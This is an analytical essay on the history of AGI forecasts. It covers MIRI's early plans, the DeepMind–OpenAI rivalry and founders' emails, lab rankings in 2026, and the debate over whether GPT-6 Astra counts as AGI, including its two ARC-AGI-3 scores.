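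The Singularity Institute planned to build the AI itself. Until 2006, it wrote in its tax filings that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant safe and beneficial to people. In 2007 it changed this to developing "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AGI. In 2013 the institute, now called MIRI, put research first and said it would build a smarter-than-human AI only "as necessary". By then it described its past output as "three kinds of research" (MIRI 2013).

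People disagree about how long the plan lasted. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, says that MIRI still planned to build a world-altering AI itself in about 2013. He cites a sentence from that time, according to which Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI "or at least, a functional equivalent" creating it. Someone who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade replied that in those years they were mainly trying to solve alignment and help the field grow. Others remember MIRI switching around 2016 to the more modest plan of building a limited AI that would do one thing to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. These accounts could all be accurate, because different people at MIRI seem to have had different plans, and it kept much of its research confidential from 2018.

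In December 2020 MIRI's leaders announced that the research programme they had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". They had lost hope of solving alignment in time, and in 2023 the institute made its priority an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Any plan MIRI still had to build the AI seems to have ended around 2020. MIRI says this was because it could not make such an AI safe. It has said much less about whether its designs would have worked, although its early forecasts depended on that.

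People around MIRI had known for some time that its approach might not be the fastest. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower programs, very different from a system designed with safety in mind. If so, a small team that insisted on a safe design was likely to lose the race even if its theory was right.

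Dai, who had been arguing against the plan since 2004, thinks it was a mistake even if alignment was easy. A small team working quickly and in secret could never be sure that it had found every hidden problem. If it was cautious enough to recognise this, it would never switch the AI on, which made the plan pointless, and if it went ahead anyway, it was reckless. He compares this with cryptography, where researchers have published proofs that a system was secure and then discovered years later that one of the assumptions was wrong. One reply is that any other group that built such an AI would face the same problem, so the plan might still have been the least bad option. That could justify trying, but it would not have given the team any better reason to be confident that it had succeeded.

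### Do the early dates still count against Yudkowsky?

Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, wrote his criticism because Yudkowsky had begun saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and many readers were deferring to him. He argued that Yudkowsky had a habit of making dramatic predictions too confidently. His clearest examples were the nanotechnology guess and the institute's forecast for its own AI.

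Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had been about 20 and had long since disowned these views. On his website he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. This is a good reply to the question of how far to trust him now, since people learn from mistakes they made at 20. Garfinkel objected that Yudkowsky had explained at length why he was wrong about alignment, but not why he was wrong about dates. That is mostly right, though Yudkowsky had once made fun of a "certain teenaged futurist" and his dates, and conceded that readers might consider them relevant. The disavowal also doesn't cover what he wrote in 2005 about a few brilliant people, or his side of the debate with Hanson, and the forecast remains part of the institute's record even though he disowned it.

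The institute called its date "only a guess", which is a fair answer to a charge of overprecision but not to one of overestimation. Its range was fifteen years wide, which is more careful than Simon's ten-year deadline or most of Lenat's. One defender thought it sounded like a range that the institute was 70% sure of. If so, the squared error for the miss is 0.7² = 0.49, about twice the 0.25 for a forecast of 50% but well below the 0.81 for one of 90%. The same defender argued that in 2000 it was not crazy to expect AGI by 2020. That may be true, but the institute was predicting when *its own* AI would surpass people. It hedged about the date and the money but left out the possibility that its design would not work.

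Critics also complained that Garfinkel had picked examples that made Yudkowsky look bad. He had said so himself in a heading, and had acknowledged that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He also had not properly read some of the technical papers. His list is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often Yudkowsky is right, but it is still good evidence that these particular predictions failed, because how he chose them doesn't affect what happened in 2010 or 2020.

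Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that people who look better have often just made fewer big claims. Yudkowsky had taken the risks of AI seriously years before most researchers did, and many of them later shared his concern. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative but said that this was a separate question from whether to trust his probabilities. Garfinkel is right, because someone can be among the first to notice an important problem and still be far too sure of when it will arrive or who will solve it.

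## Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the question of who was ahead, 2010–2026

DeepMind and OpenAI later set out to build general intelligence, as Webmind and the Singularity Institute had, and both reached the front of the field. Shane Legg had worked at Webmind before he started DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference. OpenAI started in December 2015, largely because its founders were afraid that DeepMind would build general intelligence first.

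### DeepMind's bet on learning

DeepMind's founders expected general intelligence to come from systems that learn for themselves. Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards it receives. They started with games because games have scores and a program can play them millions of times.

In 2013 DeepMind gave a neural network the screen images and the score of old Atari video games, but not the rules. The network estimated how many future points each possible action would bring, and the program usually chose the action with the highest estimate. After each action, training moved the estimate toward a target:

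$$\text{target} = \text{reward now} + \gamma \times \text{highest estimate on the next screen}$$

Here γ is slightly less than 1, so points count for a little less the later they come. Suppose the network estimates that moving the paddle left is worth 6 points. The move earns nothing immediately, but the network estimates that the best action on the next screen is worth 10. If γ is 0.99, the target is 9.9, and training raises the estimate from 6 toward 9.9. With this method, DeepMind's program beat earlier ones on six of seven games and an expert human player on three.

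In those years many researchers avoided talking about general intelligence because earlier promises had embarrassed the field. They also underestimated how fast learning systems would improve. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that computers might need another ten years to beat a top professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a top professional, in March 2016. In late 2017 its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

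DeepMind's technical bet therefore succeeded, but its larger bet on human-level AI has not yet done so. In 2011 Legg gave a range of dates for human-level AI centred on about 2028, so his forecast can't yet be judged.

### OpenAI's bet on size

Many of the OpenAI founders' private emails are public because Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a jury rejected his claims in May 2026 because he had filed too late, without deciding whether they had merit. The emails are better evidence of what the founders believed than their public statements are. But OpenAI (2024) published its own selection of them to rebut Musk, and some of the emails were attempts to win over a donor.

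OpenAI is now known for betting that neural networks would keep improving with more size, data and computing power, but it started with a different view. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote that AI still lacked key ideas, that these came from top people, and that big clusters of computers played "a less important role". By June 2017 he thought that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. By then, OpenAI had found that training a program to play the video game Dota 2 took far more computing power than it had expected.

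In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that neural networks "were right all along" and had only needed modern hardware. He still thought several key ideas were missing, but expected researchers to find them once they could run large enough experiments. He also thought AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware.

| Prediction, June–July 2017 | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
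| Master the one-against-one version of Dota 2 | July 2017 | Beat the world's best players on 11 August 2017 |
| "Completely solve" adversarial examples, small changes to an image that fool a network | August 2017 | Still unsolved in 2026 |
| A robot hand that solves a Rubik's Cube, spins a pen or rotates two balls | December 2017 | Solved the cube in October 2019, using a different learning method |
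| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Not solved |
| AI proves a long-standing conjecture | July 2020 | Neural networks had not done so, but were proving major ones by 2026 |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the university world finals in September 2025 |
| Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | Arguable in 2020, clearly true after ChatGPT in November 2022 |
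| Hardware for neural networks gets 10 times faster every year for four to five years | 2021–22 | Nvidia's leading chip became about 8 times faster in five years |

Sutskever's forecast for Dota 2, which his team was already close to mastering, was off by only a month, but he was far too optimistic about almost everything else. His hardware forecast implied a speedup of at least 10,000 times. Companies made up for some of the shortfall by buying far more chips, which is one reason the $10 billion now looks so low. By late 2025 OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing over eight years.

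He was also wrong about the method. He expected researchers to find the algorithm for AGI by having programs compete in simulated worlds, and in January 2018 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, called this a "credible path" that Dota and AlphaGo had validated. OpenAI instead took the lead with models that predicted the next word in text. In December 2018, Altman's update to Musk still put Dota and robot hands ahead of language. Altman hoped that the language work would produce short stories and "a good dialogue bot" the next year. Reinforcement learning became important again in 2024, when OpenAI used it to train language models to reason through problems step by step, but these models had already learned from text.

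The best evidence for the bet on size came in January 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They trained many language models and measured each one's loss, which is high when a model gives the actual next word a low probability. With a well-chosen model size and enough data, the loss *L* fell smoothly as the computing power *C* used in training increased:

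$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11% (multiplying it by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89), and a thousand times as much cuts it by 29%. This gave OpenAI a way to measure whether a bigger system was better, which Lenat and Goertzel never had, and OpenAI could check it on small models before paying for a large one. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 from the year before.

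The curve did not show what a model with a lower loss could do. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote in August 2020 that GPT-3 had "no idea what it's talking about". When they described someone mixing a little grape juice into cranberry juice and drinking it, GPT-3 continued the story with the drinker's death. They were right that GPT-3 made such mistakes, but later models made far fewer, partly because they were larger.

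### The fear that DeepMind would win

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015, Altman proposed the project that became OpenAI to Musk, writing that if someone was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (The Decoder, *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"*, 2024). In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

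That month he also estimated the danger. He thought the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" in two to three years might not pass 50% but would probably pass 10%. If he meant the chance that DeepMind would build a general intelligence by early 2019, his squared error was a respectable 0.01 to 0.25, depending on where between 10% and 50% his estimate lay. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors".

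OpenAI's founders had good reason to think they were behind. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, had around 100,000 graphics chips, while OpenAI had 600. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later agreed in testimony that Google had been by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. But the founders' emails are poor evidence about DeepMind's intentions. Nando de Freitas, a former senior researcher there, called most of their claims about the company "absolute rubbish".

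Moore and Healy describe a pattern in which people facing hard tasks overestimate themselves while fearing that others are ahead. OpenAI's private emails fit this pattern better than the public boasts do. In 2017 OpenAI's leaders expected robotics to be solved within three years, but they also thought Google had an enormous head start.

Brockman's January 2018 email to Musk is an exception. He called OpenAI's team the "most talent dense" in the field and wrote that it was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Researchers still haven't solved it. But Brockman was answering a donor who had threatened to leave, so he had a reason to sound confident.

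### "0%. Not 1%"

On 31 January 2018 Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He was forwarding a chart of submissions to a leading conference, sent by Andrej Karpathy, who ran Tesla's AI work. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Brockman replied that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers. The chart was a reasonable guide to who was doing the most research, but that was a poor way to predict who would build the best system.

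Musk thought failure could still be avoided, since in the next sentence he called for "immediate and dramatic action". The next day he endorsed Karpathy's suggestion that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, writing that no other path "could even hope to hold a candle to Google". He left OpenAI's board that February.

In his most quoted forecast, from 26 December 2018, Musk put the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", but only "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) describes this as the chance Musk gave the company if it could not raise billions of dollars.

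A conditional forecast is like a bet that both sides call off if the condition fails. If Musk's 0% forecast had applied, its Brier score would have been 1, the worst possible. A 1% forecast would have scored 0.99², or 0.98, which is barely better. The difference is much larger in betting, because someone who believes 1% should bet on the event at odds better than 99 to 1, while someone who believes 0% should refuse at any odds.

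There is a good case that the condition failed, because OpenAI's resources surely changed dramatically in 2019. That March, OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. OpenAI had announced $1 billion in commitments when it started, but as a nonprofit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024).

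But Musk had also written that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI did not get that much. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called Microsoft's billion "merely petty cash" beside what the company would need. Microsoft reportedly added about $2 billion over the next few years, so its investment averaged less than $1 billion a year between Musk's email and the end of 2022. By then OpenAI had released GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and Google was racing to respond. Microsoft reportedly invested another $10 billion in January 2023.

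The 0% estimate by itself was therefore never cleanly tested, but Musk was wrong about how much money OpenAI needed and how soon. He also seems to have been wrong about whether it could raise the money. Brockman's notes from November 2017 record Musk saying that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw a figure of $10 billion. He may well have been right about donations, which OpenAI eventually stopped relying on. A few days after the "0%" email, he wrote that OpenAI's leaders were underestimating their competitors and that it would "only get further behind." That second prediction was unconditional, and it turned out to be wrong.

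Altman expressed similar doubts almost two years later, writing on 1 October 2020 that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), part of a newsletter that reprints court documents, quotes the line. OpenAI had released GPT-3, its biggest technical success until then, four months earlier. Altman may still have thought his company was well behind DeepMind, or he may have been arguing for more money, as Musk had been. OpenAI released ChatGPT before it received most of the billions.

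### From "hopeless" to "code red"

By October 2022 Altman was thinking about how to keep other companies from catching up. In an email that Willison (2026) reproduces, he told OpenAI's board that he wanted to give away a model about as capable as GPT-3, small enough to run on people's own computers, before a rival did. He thought this would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had invented the transformer, the type of neural network ChatGPT runs on, and had its own chatbot, but had been reluctant to release it. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" that December, and in April 2023 the company merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind. Musk had based his forecasts on research and money, and had left out how willing each company was to release an imperfect product.

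At an event in India in June 2023, the investor Rajan Anandan asked Altman how three excellent engineers with about $10 million might build something like OpenAI's models. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" (large models that other products build on), that it was their job to try anyway, and that he believed both things. Critics have quoted the remark ever since. When headlines repeated only the first part, Altman objected that the question had been about competing with $10 million.

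The remark was therefore only about competitors with tiny budgets, though it is often taken as a prediction that nobody would catch OpenAI. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had started in 2021, raised billions of dollars from investors and soon caught up with OpenAI.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of reasoning, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on, at about $5.6 million. That figure covered only the final training run and left out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the 2,048 Nvidia chips it used, which alone would have cost far more than $10 million. DeepSeek showed that a rival could catch up for much less than OpenAI was spending, but this did not disprove Altman's claim, although many people thought it had. It did weaken OpenAI's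 claim, made the month before, to be "the leading AI research lab", because the lead was clearly small. Altman conceded that OpenAI would keep less of a lead than in previous years.

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many tests. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" of his own, delaying work on advertising and other projects so that staff could improve ChatGPT. Google and OpenAI had swapped positions in three years, and each had at one time looked safely ahead.

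### Who led in 2026

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines about ten tests of coding, science and office work into an Intelligence Index, which gives a rough record of which company was ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was first in January 2026 (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*). Anthropic had passed it by February (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's best model by about five points (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*).

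In September, changes to a set of tests closed the gap between two models within a week, though neither model had changed. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 61, against 66 for Claude Fable 5.1, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. Four days later, Artificial Analysis dropped a science test that had become too easy and added new ones, and the scores became 55 and 57. Three days after that, it added tests of command-line work and office automation, and both models scored 53. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that they were tied for first, with Astra costing about 40% as much per task.

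These were sensible changes. The company was also increasing the share of secret questions, which models cannot have memorised. But the five-point lead was not very secure, since replacing a few tests erased it. Scores also can't be compared across versions. Claude Fable 5, for example, had 64.9 points in June and 50 in September.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65, and "the frontier changed hands again", as PYMNTS put it in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out shortly afterwards and ranked second. But Fable 5.2 led only on its most expensive setting. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that one setting lower it tied with its rivals at 62. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists tests that Astra wins, including a test of multistep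 professional work in which it beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost. OpenAI chose which tests to advertise, but a customer who cares about price could reasonably call Astra the better model.

### Gaps in months and days

A lead is easier to interpret in months than in points. Researchers measure it by finding when the leader first reached a certain level and how much later a rival did. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first competitor to pass it on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, about a year later. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after OpenAI previewed o1.

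The research group Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. According to the post that Musk answered in March 2026, his company xAI was also seven months behind its American rivals, so the gap between two American labs could be as large as the average gap between the countries.

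These figures depend on when companies release their models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, so outsiders then would have badly misjudged its position. The leading labs still wait a while before releasing their strongest models.

One result from October 2026 gives a glimpse of those hidden models. It concerned 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that even the best method would need exponential time, about 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Many other results in computer science relied on it.

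OpenAI published an AI refutation on 26 October, with a computer-checked proof. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and dated the central discovery to 16 October, when an unreleased Claude model made it without human input. OpenAI published first. Anthropic had its algorithm ten days before that, but OpenAI's model must also have found its proof some time before publication, so these dates don't establish who found one first.

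## Statements in 2025 and 2026 that AGI was solved, due or already here

While the leading companies kept overtaking one another, their chief executives were also putting dates on AGI. Some of those dates have now passed.

| Claim | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" | End of 2025, or April 2026 at the latest | Missed |
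| Amodei, October 2024: "powerful AI" could come "as early as 2026" | None | Cannot fail |
| Altman, January 2025: OpenAI knows how to build AGI | None | Undecided |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | True of programming, hardly true elsewhere |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed for the industry |
| Altman, October 2025: an automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own account |
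| Musk, January 2026: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Altman, August 2026: AGI could come by the end of the year | End of 2026 | Not yet due |

Musk's 2024 forecast is the easiest to score because he defined AGI and said when he expected it. No AI system available in April 2026 was smarter than the smartest human at everything, or close to it. Musk had already moved the date at Davos in January 2026.

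Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more careful. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. He wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Five months later, in March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it *expected* such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, which is a forecast that can be proved wrong.

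### Who writes the code?

The same month, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. He was talking about programmers in general, not just those at Anthropic.

The forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September was badly wrong for the industry as a whole. In April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive said AI had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in its projects, and Google's chief executive said the share at his company was over 30%. Both companies make AI tools and had good reason to use them, so the whole industry was not going to reach 90% by September. That October, Amodei defended the forecast by saying that it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies Anthropic worked with.

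Anthropic has since reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, so Amodei's prediction would have come true at most a year late if he had limited it to Anthropic. The figure is weak evidence about banks, hospitals or carmakers, whose programmers adopt new tools more slowly and work on older software.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how much programming it can do alone. An engineer can reject three attempts and accept the fourth, and the AI will still have written all of the code. OpenAI estimates that when its researchers ask its agents to write the software that runs its models, the agents succeed on their own at only 25% of the tasks.

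### "We know how to build AGI"

Altman's claim to know how to build AGI assumed that OpenAI's existing method would work. That method was to train large language models on text and then use reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. Two weeks later, after hints from OpenAI employees had started rumours that AGI already existed, he told his followers to cut their expectations "100x" (Fortune, 2025). The two statements are consistent, since he had not claimed that OpenAI had already built AGI.

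Brockman made a similar claim in April 2026. He said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that the answer was AGI. The method has continued to produce better models, which supports both men's claims, but OpenAI's staff were still adding to it. The researchers responsible for the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released that September, credited people with every core idea they named, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). This suggests that in January 2025 OpenAI had a promising direction but not yet a complete method.

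Altman's forecast about agents is easier to check. By the end of 2025 many programmers were handing work to agents. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole freelance projects in other fields, such as architecture, video and data analysis. When it launched in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That rate is too low to sustain a freelancer's work, so outside programming Altman's forecast was too early. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported.

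### The research intern

OpenAI did better with a narrower goal. In October 2025 Altman said the company wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, and added, "We may totally fail at this goal." In early September 2026 OpenAI announced it had the intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) explains that by "intern" OpenAI meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

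The figures OpenAI published with the announcement mostly measured how much its staff used the agents. For every eight hours of human work, agents put in 3.1 working days. That shows demand but not success, since failed attempts can also use a lot of computing power.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that between March and October, the share of tasks agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. Agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them. OpenAI acknowledged that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

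The agents fail at about two-thirds of day-long tasks, but they may still count as interns. Human interns also fail at many tasks, and the people who work with the agents seem to value them. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. In an internal survey that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. Brown and the surveyed researchers all work for OpenAI, which set the goal, defined it and announced that it had met it. Still, it seems fair to count this promise as kept, because the definition is modest and the evidence fits it. Like Sutskever's forecast for Dota 2, the promise concerned something OpenAI was already close to doing.

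### Did OpenAI declare AGI?

In August 2026 Altman said AGI could arrive by the end of the year, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company was "80 per cent of the way" there. Both remarks come from a TIME report cited in The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds*. Chen's figure has the same weakness as Goertzel's "¾ finished", because nobody knows how much work the whole job involves.

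On 3 September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Brockman told reporters that the company might already have reached AGI. News outlets disagreed about how strong his claim was. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), citing the *Washington Post*, reported that he had said Astra qualified as AGI. Android Authority wrote that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI and that Brockman had given a personal opinion.

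The second account fits OpenAI's own words better. The company's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned" but did not claim that it was AGI. At an official briefing, Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his own view. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes his full remark as "For me personally, I do think we're there." He left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

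He was also vague about which model had reached AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model", but that OpenAI would cross most people's threshold with one of them. He said the founders had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". At the briefing he predicted that in a couple of years people would date AGI to about this time, a forecast about opinion that a survey could check in 2028.

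Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. A few days after the launch, he posted that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that this was his second such announcement of the year, and that he had cited the popularity of AI agents in the first. Between the two announcements, he had called the term effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*.

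### The case for Astra

The best evidence for Brockman's view comes from mathematics. Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath, is at the level of professional research. Astra scored 97.6% on it, compared with 83.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1.

Astra also produced new mathematical results, which seem to go further than the important new theorem Simon predicted in 1957. Prime numbers thin out as they get larger, but mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of them are at most 246 apart. That bound stood for more than a decade until Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. Astra helped to lower it further, to 186. It also improved an estimate of how large the gaps between primes can be, changing a term that had stayed the same for over 80 years.

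OpenAI's most famous proof of those weeks shows what the company could do, but it is weaker evidence that Astra, the model on sale, was AGI. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem that asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions. But as AGI Society notes, a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra only formalised and checked it.

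Brockman put more weight on computer use, in which the model looks at a screen and works the mouse and keyboard as a person would. He had wanted this since 2015. Until recently, programmers had to write a separate connection for each program an AI was to use, and many programs did not allow one. Brockman called a model that can operate any screen "almost this universal connector". Computer use does make a system more general, because it opens up most office work at once.

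Judging by its scores, Astra can attempt almost any office task but often fails. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that gives partial credit, it scored 72.6%, only slightly above the 70.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On AutomationBench, which tests business tasks that run across several programs, Astra scored 41.4%, more than twice GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1%.

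### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

OpenAI also advertised a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and most of the argument in September was about this number. The nonprofit ARC Prize designed the test to measure how well a system learns something new. Each task is a small turn-based game without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then plan how to reach the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a program that wins by trying everything scores poorly.

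ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions people need to finish a level, and found that people can solve every game. If the median person finishes a level in 40 actions, a program that finishes in 35 has learned the level at least as efficiently, while one that needs 400 has mostly been guessing.

ARC Prize reported two results, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They differ because of the harness, the software that shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers from one move to the next. For example, Astra might press a button, see a block turn, and work out in its private reasoning that two more presses will open a gate. The harness controls whether Astra still has that reasoning on its next move.

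- In ARC Prize's Standard harness, that reasoning disappears after the move. Astra keeps only the notes it chose to write, so if it did not write down the idea about the gate, it has to work it out again.
- The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own system, which keeps the private reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long. Astra still has the idea about the gate on the next move.

Memory affected the score far more than the amount of reasoning did. In the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed. With the adapter, its score never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning switched off, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasised.

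The higher score, 99.9%, is the better measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. Critics took the lower score as the real one, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers objected to the higher score's dependence on proprietary software. But the adapter does not tell Astra anything about the games. A person who forgot every thought after each move, apart from a few notes, would also play badly, but that would not mean she could not learn. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same treatment. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to pass under those conditions.

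The most widely shared comparison was misleading, however. OpenAI's table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard setup. With both models in that setup, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. OpenAI had already argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official setup lowered its models' scores. Keeping the private reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). So some of the apparent leap came from the change in setup, but a large part came from the model.

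Another company's result makes the 99.9% less remarkable. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reported that Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.16% to 99.95% when it used the company's harness. The company was testing its own product, and its conditions may have differed from ARC Prize's. But if a near-perfect score made Astra AGI, the same reasoning would apply to Opus 5, and nobody announced an AGI era for that model.

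Before launching the test, ARC Prize was too cautious in expecting that AI would keep needing many more actions than people even when it solved the games. With the adapter, Astra beat the median person on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." Its reason, which is a good one, is that the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of life.

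### Marcus's ten tasks

Neither Brockman nor Huang said what definition or test he was using. Gary Marcus replied to Huang that such a claim needs a clear definition and convincing evidence. He pointed to a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, drew up for a bet that runs to the end of 2027. They agreed that doing at least eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

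Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Others are much harder, including writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, turning any published proof into a form that a computer can check, making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. There is plausible evidence that Astra can do the video game and proof tasks, but nobody has shown that it can do eight of the tasks.

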